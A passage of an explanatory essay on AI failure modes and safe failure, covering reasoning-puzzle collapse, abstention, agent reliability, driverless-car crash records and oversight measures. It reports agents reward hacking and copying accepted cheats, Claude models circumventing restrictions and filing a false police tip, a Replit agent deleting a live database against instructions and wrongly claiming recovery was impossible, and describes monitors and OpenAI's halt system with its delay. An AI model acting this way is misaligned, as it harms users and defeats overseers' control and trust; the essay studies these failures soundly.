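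Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and replied that models had already failed at the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The models also weren't running out of room on the Tower of Hanoi. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, and Lawsen himself estimated that the space allowed was enough for about 12 disks.

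A replication supported one side on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on river crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not be the problem, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four but did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, probably because those puzzles leave very few safe moves. The researchers ran only ten trials of each puzzle.

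They also had two copies of the model take turns on the Tower of Hanoi. This made the results worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. In most of these trials, the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. In a real machine, that would waste time and electricity, but it would be a much safer failure than an illegal move.

Some of the collapse follows from the way the test is scored. An attempt counts only if every move is right, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of its moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle, and its errors are independent:

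| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A chart of these results would show a collapse between eight and 12 disks, although the model is no worse at any single move.

Real models don't fit this simple picture exactly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Its early mistakes with eight disks suggest an error on one move in 40, but at that rate it would have failed more than half of its attempts at five disks. Its chance of error per move must therefore have been higher in the larger puzzle.

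Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason. At each step, a language model has to pick out the few earlier symbols that matter and ignore the rest. If it does this slightly imprecisely, every irrelevant symbol adds a little noise, and a long task contains more of them. The model writes a wrong symbol once the noise crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

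1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²)).

With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly, even though the noise grows steadily.

They tested the formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in almost every case, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again. A version of the formula with uncorrelated errors fits about as well, so the good fit is not strong evidence about how the noise builds up. But it shows that a sudden drop in accuracy need not mean that a model has suddenly stopped reasoning.

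Later models still showed the drop. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They take the abrupt drops as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts instead of working through an algorithm. This interpretation should be treated with caution because, as the table above shows, a model that followed the algorithm with rare slips would also show an abrupt drop. Newer models may get further before they fail, but when each added disk doubles the number of moves, even a model that makes a tenth as many errors per move can handle only three or four more disks.

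None of these failures hurt anyone, because the score measures only whether the solution was right. If a robot had to move real disks, the simulator that checks the moves could reject an illegal move before the robot made it. The robot would then stop with the puzzle unfinished, so a collapse in accuracy would lead to a safe state. This works because it is easy to check whether a move is legal, but many tasks people give to AI agents have no such checker.

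### Knowing when not to answer

A person who reads "My dog was prescribed 5 mg of this drug per kilogram, how much should I give her?" will ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. The researchers collected more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer from 20 datasets. Some lacked a necessary fact, some rested on a false assumption, and others asked about things nobody knows. The researchers made some of the questions themselves by deleting everything but the final question from mathematics and science problems.

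The researchers gave these questions to 20 models and measured how often each one abstained when it should. They counted any response that admitted uncertainty or pointed out what was missing as abstaining. Results varied widely between datasets, with models abstaining almost every time on one set of famous unknowns and almost never on a set of medical questions with missing information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect.

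Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. When a question left out a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented it and calculated a precise answer from it. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, it answered more questions correctly but abstained no more often, and on some datasets less often.

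The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, developers may only have to teach models to act on that distinction, not how to make it. In AbstentionBench, a simple instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, without making them abstain much more on questions they could answer.

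These figures are approximate, because another language model classified which responses counted as abstention, and it agreed with human judges only 88% of the time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Unfamiliar kinds of input are a harder case, because the model may have no internal sign that anything is wrong. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took a network trained to recognise six kinds of object, showed it four new kinds, and looked at where it placed them in its internal map of images. The network pulled familiar objects outwards into separate clusters and left most of the new ones near the middle, where a detector could find them. But it placed some new objects inside the familiar clusters, where a detector using only this map could not have told them apart from familiar ones.

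### Why training can reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the other 40. If it guesses instead, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will pick the one that guesses, and training that uses this score as a reward will push a model toward guessing.

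If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model's score falls to 28, while the abstaining model still scores 60. With a three-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score under Chow's rule only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards of this kind explain their results on reasoning. They followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Abstention generally improved while the models learned from example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded the models for answers a program could check. This evidence is suggestive, but they did not test whether a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers would abstain more.

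The puzzle tests have the same flaw. A model that reported that a river crossing was impossible scored zero, the same as a model whose moves broke the rules. Developers who train models on such scores teach them to list moves even when the puzzle has no solution.

### Accuracy and reliability

A question with a missing fact calls for one decision about whether to answer. An *AI agent*, which uses tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task, has to make many such decisions, and its errors can change things in the world. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure four properties besides accuracy:

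- **consistency**, whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- **robustness**, whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions or a tool breaks
- **predictability**, whether its confidence matches its success
- **safety**, how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are.

One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first consists of 165 research problems from the GAIA benchmark, which require browsing and working with files. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions.

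An agent that always solves the same eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two has the same accuracy as one that solves each task 80% of the time. To measure the difference, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and take the average. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. A company could give a person the two tasks the first agent always fails, but the second agent could fail on any of the ten, so the company wouldn't know which ones to reassign.

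Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which averages the first three properties, improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose much more. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail on purpose, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

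After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how sure it was that it had succeeded. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. But good calibration doesn't show which results to check, so they also measured how often a successful task got a higher confidence score than a failed one. That rate had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

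As problems got harder across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, some models became less consistent, while others became more consistent because failing every time also counts as consistency. The cost of a task became less predictable for most models. Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on the hardest problems, so with a fixed budget, some runs might end halfway through.

### How much harm do failures do?

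On the airline tasks, another language model read the full record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity. It rated the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Newer models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. These failures fall between harmless and catastrophic, which contradicts the claim that there are only two outcomes. For example, a customer who is charged $50 too much loses money, but the airline can refund it.

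We learn much less from the test about the worst failures. After correcting for faulty tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had only 26 airline tasks left, or 130 runs at five per task. Even if an agent caused no severe violations in those runs, we could conclude by the rule of thumb from car trips only that its rate of severe violations is probably below about 2%. The severity scale also has a ceiling, so a severe violation counts as much as four trivial ones whether it is a wrong refund of a few thousand dollars or the loss of every customer's data. Rabanser and colleagues recognise the problem of rare disasters and leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide safety problems.

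Few tests measure physical harm, but driving simulations can. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method that searches for dangerous traffic. It starts with a recording of real driving and changes the path of one or more nearby vehicles. It then runs the complete driving system in the altered scene and scores the result by collisions, broken traffic laws and passenger discomfort. After many attempts, it keeps the change that gave the worst score.

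Collisions rose by 376%. The driving system also became less accurate at perceiving other vehicles and predicting their movements, but the ride became only slightly less comfortable, so a test that measured only comfort would have missed almost all of the danger. Retraining the system on the dangerous scenes reduced collisions, but it still crashed in 17.7% of those scenes.

That figure doesn't estimate the risk on real roads, because the search deliberately picks the worst traffic it can find. Engineers can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each scene by how likely it is in normal driving. In one example, a system had to find the runway in camera images. It failed in 0.6% of random tests and in 57% of the cases chosen by a targeted search. After weighting, the search gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58%, so it provided many more failures to study without distorting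 the estimate. However, the weights are only as accurate as the engineers' model of normal conditions.

### Failures that spread

All of these tests examine one model at a time, so they can't show whether one agent's failure makes other agents more likely to fail.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code that targeted the tests, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could abort or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

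Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and registered the design and predictions of each experiment before it began. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

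This pattern resembles the two clusters in the two-outcome claim. If nobody cheats, the team stays honest, but once the check accepts one cheat, nearly everyone copies it. The individual agents haven't changed, so a company that tested each one alone would not have expected the cheating to spread.

Agents seem to cheat partly because they treat acceptance as permission. Vaid gave some single agents an empty record and one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 44% cheated. Only 6% of team agents with an empty record and no such sentence did. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line added to the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still copied, probably because the record also showed them code that worked.

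Catching cheats did not prevent more cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer, using the same model as the workers, read each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so a copy of a model doesn't always share its blind spots. Even so, 34% of the workers who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. The reviewer would presumably have rejected their code too, which would have kept cheats out of the company's software, but less and less of the work would have been usable.

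The effect also had limits. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one cheater and left all submissions unlabelled. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% versus 32%). Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

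Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned the others early. When the record contained one cheater and the code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, two did. Once the check had accepted the cheat, though, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before that decision.

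It is uncertain how far this applies to other agents. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. Results also differed greatly between models. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

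## Records of systems in use

Vaid planted most of the first cheats, and AdvSim searches for the worst traffic it can find. Experiments like these can show how a system fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Measuring that requires counting both the failures and the occasions when nothing went wrong. Companies that run driverless cars come closest to doing this, because American regulators make them report crashes and the cars record their mileage.

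### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car has no one at the wheel to take over, so engineers have to decide in advance what it should do when it can't continue. SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, calls the state the car should reach a *minimal risk condition*, defined in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't go on. California's rules define it more loosely as a low-risk operating condition and require driverless cars to be able to reach it on their own.

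The standard doesn't prescribe how the car gets there. The car may brake in its lane, pull over or drive back to its depot. A car with one broken camera may still be able to reach the depot, while one that has lost all its sensors can probably only brake where it is. This flexibility allows graceful degradation, provided the software correctly detects what has failed.

In "minimal risk condition", "minimal" means only the lowest risk among the available options. A car that can't steer and stops in a fast lane at night has reached its minimal risk condition, even if a lorry hits it a minute later. The best option also depends on what has just happened around the car, which the sensors may have missed.

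### Waymo's crashes by severity

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crash record and compares it with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles and approximate totals calculated from Waymo's figures. The rows overlap because a serious-injury crash also counts as an injury crash.

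| Result of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, total | Human drivers, expected total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |

About 180 of the 183 injury crashes caused no serious injury or death. In 41% of the reported collisions that didn't involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour, which usually means dents and scratches. Like the crashes of human drivers, these failures vary widely in severity, so the two-outcome claim is wrong about driverless cars if it means that failures cluster at the extremes.

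Less than 2% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with nearly 6% of those expected from human drivers. Waymo had only three such crashes, too few to measure the share precisely. With slightly worse luck it might have had eight or nine, which would bring the share close to 5%. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report. Still, we would expect milder crashes from cars that keep to the speed limit and brake early, since both lower the speed of any collision that still happens.

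The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones. Waymo doesn't say who was at fault. Its cars could have done little to avoid some of these crashes, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Others might have happened because a Waymo car braked when a human would have kept going, but the totals don't show how many crashes were of each kind.

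The latest peer-reviewed study covers a shorter distance, 56.7 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, analysed crash reports that Waymo had to file with the federal government. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. Waymo's own researchers did the study, but outsiders can check the counts against the public reports.

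### How far to trust the comparison

The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish than Waymo's. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while people often don't call the police after a crash. The US government estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. An error in the correction therefore couldn't plausibly account for the whole difference.

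Waymo's apparent advantage over human drivers also depends on the city. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where Waymo operates, and 2.49 on those in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, so its rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles.

Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested the point about old cars using insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo's cars led to 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models did. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

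The comparison leaves out motorways and includes little driving in snow, which hardly ever falls in these cities. The evidence is strongest for crashes of middling severity, but it can't establish how often the cars kill people. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance. By the rule of thumb for safe trips, even a record with no deaths would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is barely better than average.

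### A car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

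Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their reports, which Cruise published in January 2024, show that the second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's software was supposed to keep the car still after some collisions and move it out of traffic after others. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over. A camera on the left side had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something serious had happened and would have stayed put.

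Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Like freezing the controls of the chemical reactor in England, it is safe in most situations but was unsafe in this one. Where the Cruise car should have stopped depended on what it had hit, and it relied on software that had got this wrong. A pressure sensor under the car, or a remote operator who had to approve any movement after a collision, would have given it a second source of information.

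Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had travelled about five million miles without a driver by then. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a good record up to September 2023 was weak evidence that the fallback was safe.

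### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo cars stopped in the street, including in the middle of intersections. The stopped cars added to the traffic jams until Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the software sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and with so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

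A request for confirmation is a form of abstention, and the staff had the same problem as radiologists who are referred more scans than they can read. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute. On a normal day, a few requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If 200 cars ask at almost the same time, the last one waits five minutes, and by then it may have a long queue of traffic behind it. Human drivers would also have hesitated at the dark lights, but each would have decided what to do without help, while the cars all ran the same software and relied on the same staff.

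Stopping was probably the right choice for any single car that couldn't tell whether the way was clear, but hundreds of stopped cars can hold up buses, fire engines and ambulances. Waymo's crash statistics would not include that harm, because they count only crashes in which something touches a Waymo car. Waymo responded to the stoppages by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This reduces the number of requests but gives up some of the caution they provided.

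### Agents that work around restrictions

Nobody publishes a record like Waymo's for AI agents. Most of what the public knows about agents' failures comes from reports of single incidents, which rarely give the number of tasks that went well.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), one of the more detailed reports, found that the company's Claude models had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data they were not supposed to have and got around limits on their own web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. In most of the cases, a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The models had a safe state available, because stopping and reporting a problem usually harms nobody.

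Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". These cases included 20 incomplete visa applications that agents filed with the State Department, which processed none of them (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

A false murder tip shows how much the outcome could depend on luck. In July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page seeking information about an unsolved killing, the model filled in the form as if it were a witness. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but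 didn't mention forms.

The model therefore broke no explicit rule. Whoever wrote the instructions had tried to list the hazards but had missed forms, so the model failed the fourth condition for failing safely, that the designers must have specified the hazard. A broader instruction, such as never to send anything to a real organisation, would have covered forms, but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks the test was meant to produce.

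The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". By Dillon and Tinsley's definition this was a near miss, since chance helped prevent the harm. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days on it, or questioned an innocent person living on the street the model named.

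### How often do agents do this?

Companies that operate agents could answer this question from their records of what their models do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of an Anthropic report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, gives some of the few published figures. Automated monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses (100 per million) and transferred data without permission in fewer than 0.0002% (two per million).

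The same model did far worse in tests that tried to provoke it. When testers wrote the beginning of its response, it took destructive actions in 18 to 25% of coding tasks, compared with 40 to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These results are consistent with the monitoring results, because the monitoring covered mostly uneventful work and the tests used situations chosen because something could go wrong. To estimate its own risk, a company needs to know how often its agents will face such situations.

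A risk estimate can mislead even when it is based on a very large count. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. Someone had set up the tests wrongly, so models that had been told they were in a simulation were connected to real systems, and they attacked some of those systems. The search found four such models. Four in 481 million is a risk of about one in 120 million, but all four came from tests that a single outside partner had built. The risk was vastly higher than that average for anyone running those tests, and probably close to zero for most other users.

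### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run software. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 business executives and almost as many companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, because Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, didn't work for databases. He tried it anyway, and it restored the data, because Replit had kept an earlier copy that the deletion hadn't touched. A user who believed the agent might have given up or started to rebuild the records by hand, and lost the data permanently.

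Lemkin's instruction was only text the model had read, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent also worked directly on the live database instead of a test copy. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically and make it easier to restore backups. Neither change makes the agent less likely to delete something, but the first makes it more likely that it deletes only test data, and the second limits the damage. If a system copies its database every hour and the agent can't change or delete the copies, a deletion destroys at most an hour of work.

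Backups can't undo every failure. If an agent emails a customer's medical records to a stranger, restoring the database won't get them back. An agent that sends messages, makes payments or publishes text therefore needs a check before it acts, while an agent that only edits files can often do without one if someone keeps the old versions.

### Teaching models to fail a task

Some developers have responded to such incidents by changing what they ask of their models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

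This rule treats an unfinished task as a safe state, which is reasonable for most office work. If an agent lacks permission to open a document, the user loses a few minutes and can ask the document's owner for access. The rule would suit most of the cases in Anthropic's report, where models got around a restriction. It would not have affected the murder tip, because the model faced no restriction there.

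Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. It is not yet known whether models will follow it. Vaid's agents also had permission to give up, and most cheated anyway once they had seen a cheat succeed. A written rule is likely to work better if training also rewards following it, so that a model scores higher for stopping and explaining why than for breaking a rule to finish.

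### Stopping a model from outside

Other safeguards don't depend on the model's cooperation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors Anthropic's tests for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It resembles the monitor in runtime assurance, which also steps in before the action. But a learned classifier can miss things, so Anthropic can't offer the kind of proof that engineers can give for a braking distance. By the time it published its October report, Anthropic had also switched off live internet access for all its internal tests, and said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

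OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built a way to stop a model that is already running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that keeps track of every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under observation.
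2. If it finds a problem, it either alerts someone or sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has withdrawn the permission, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them each time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

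If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again. A train's automatic brake follows the same principle. This design suits research, because stopping a training run for an hour costs money but endangers nobody. It would be dangerous for a model that helped run a hospital ward, because a fault in the control system would cut off a service patients needed. OpenAI uses separate arrangements for the models it offers to customers.

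Thirty-five seconds is long enough for an agent that acts every five seconds to take seven more actions, and halting it doesn't reverse what it has already done. The total delay also includes the time needed to detect the problem, which matters even more. In Philadelphia, a halt within 35 seconds would have been useless, because Anthropic took 72 days to find out that anything had happened.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places this system within a wider plan, with separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that models are now trained without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a July incident involving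 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had shown that isolated computers alone could not contain highly capable models.

OpenAI has also begun to ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as a long-term aim and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. A developer who trains a more capable model has to argue about behaviour that earlier models may never have shown, without the decades of records that aircraft engineers have from similar aircraft.

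### Limiting the damage in advance

A regulator can also limit the harm from an AI system's mistakes by restricting what the system may do. Becker's Hospital Review describes an example in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments applied to the skin.

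Oversight loosens in stages:

| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | checks a sample every week |

The doctor can prevent a mistake in the first stage, can only correct it in the second, and may never see it in the third. Reducing oversight this way makes sense if the early stages show that mistakes are rare, but 500 patients are too few to show much about very rare ones. If none of the 500 came to serious harm, the rule of thumb would put the risk below about 0.6%. That guarantee would be far too weak for a strong medicine. For a mild cream, the reassurance comes mostly from what doctors already know about the treatment rather than from the test.

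The short list limits the harm from a wrong prescription, but not from a wrong diagnosis. If the system mistook an infection for acne, the cream might do no harm while the infection got worse. The pilot would need a way to send these patients to a doctor, and the weekly sample would need to be large enough to show whether the system was missing them.

Utah fixed the stages in advance, so nobody has to decide under commercial pressure whether a lack of complaints justifies a little less checking. That is one advantage over the hospital's practice of raising its limit for unread scans after each quiet year.

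### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on failing safely. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article therefore requires resilience but lets developers choose how to achieve it.

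Article 14, on human oversight, is more specific. The people who oversee a high-risk system must, where appropriate, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Developers therefore have to work out what a safe state would be. This is easy for software that ranks job applicants, since a person can read the applications instead. If a system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid halted suddenly, it could cause the harm the button is meant to prevent, so a fallback controller would need to take over.

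These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Driverless cars mostly fall under separate EU vehicle rules, which require a minimal risk condition.

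The White House responded to Anthropic's October report by telling AI companies to notify the people affected by security incidents involving their models and to fix the problems, according to Stan. A duty to notify could shorten the time between a failure and the first attempt to fix it, which was more than two months in Philadelphia, but it doesn't make any system fail more safely.

### What incident collections leave out

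Researchers often study AI failures through collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers mostly news reports. Journalists are more likely to write about a death than about a wrong refund, so the severe failures in such a collection are easier to find than the mild ones. The effect can be very large. Take the heavy-tailed system in which each tenfold rise in cost makes a failure ten times rarer, and suppose that the chance of a report rises with the cost:

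| Cost of the failure | Failures that happen | Share that gets reported | Failures in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Over $1 million | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Failures that cost more than $100,000 make up 23% of the collection but only 1% of all failures. Someone who had seen the system make only trivial mistakes, and compared that experience with the collection, could easily conclude that the system's failures were either trivial or disastrous. This may be part of why the two-outcome claim is appealing.

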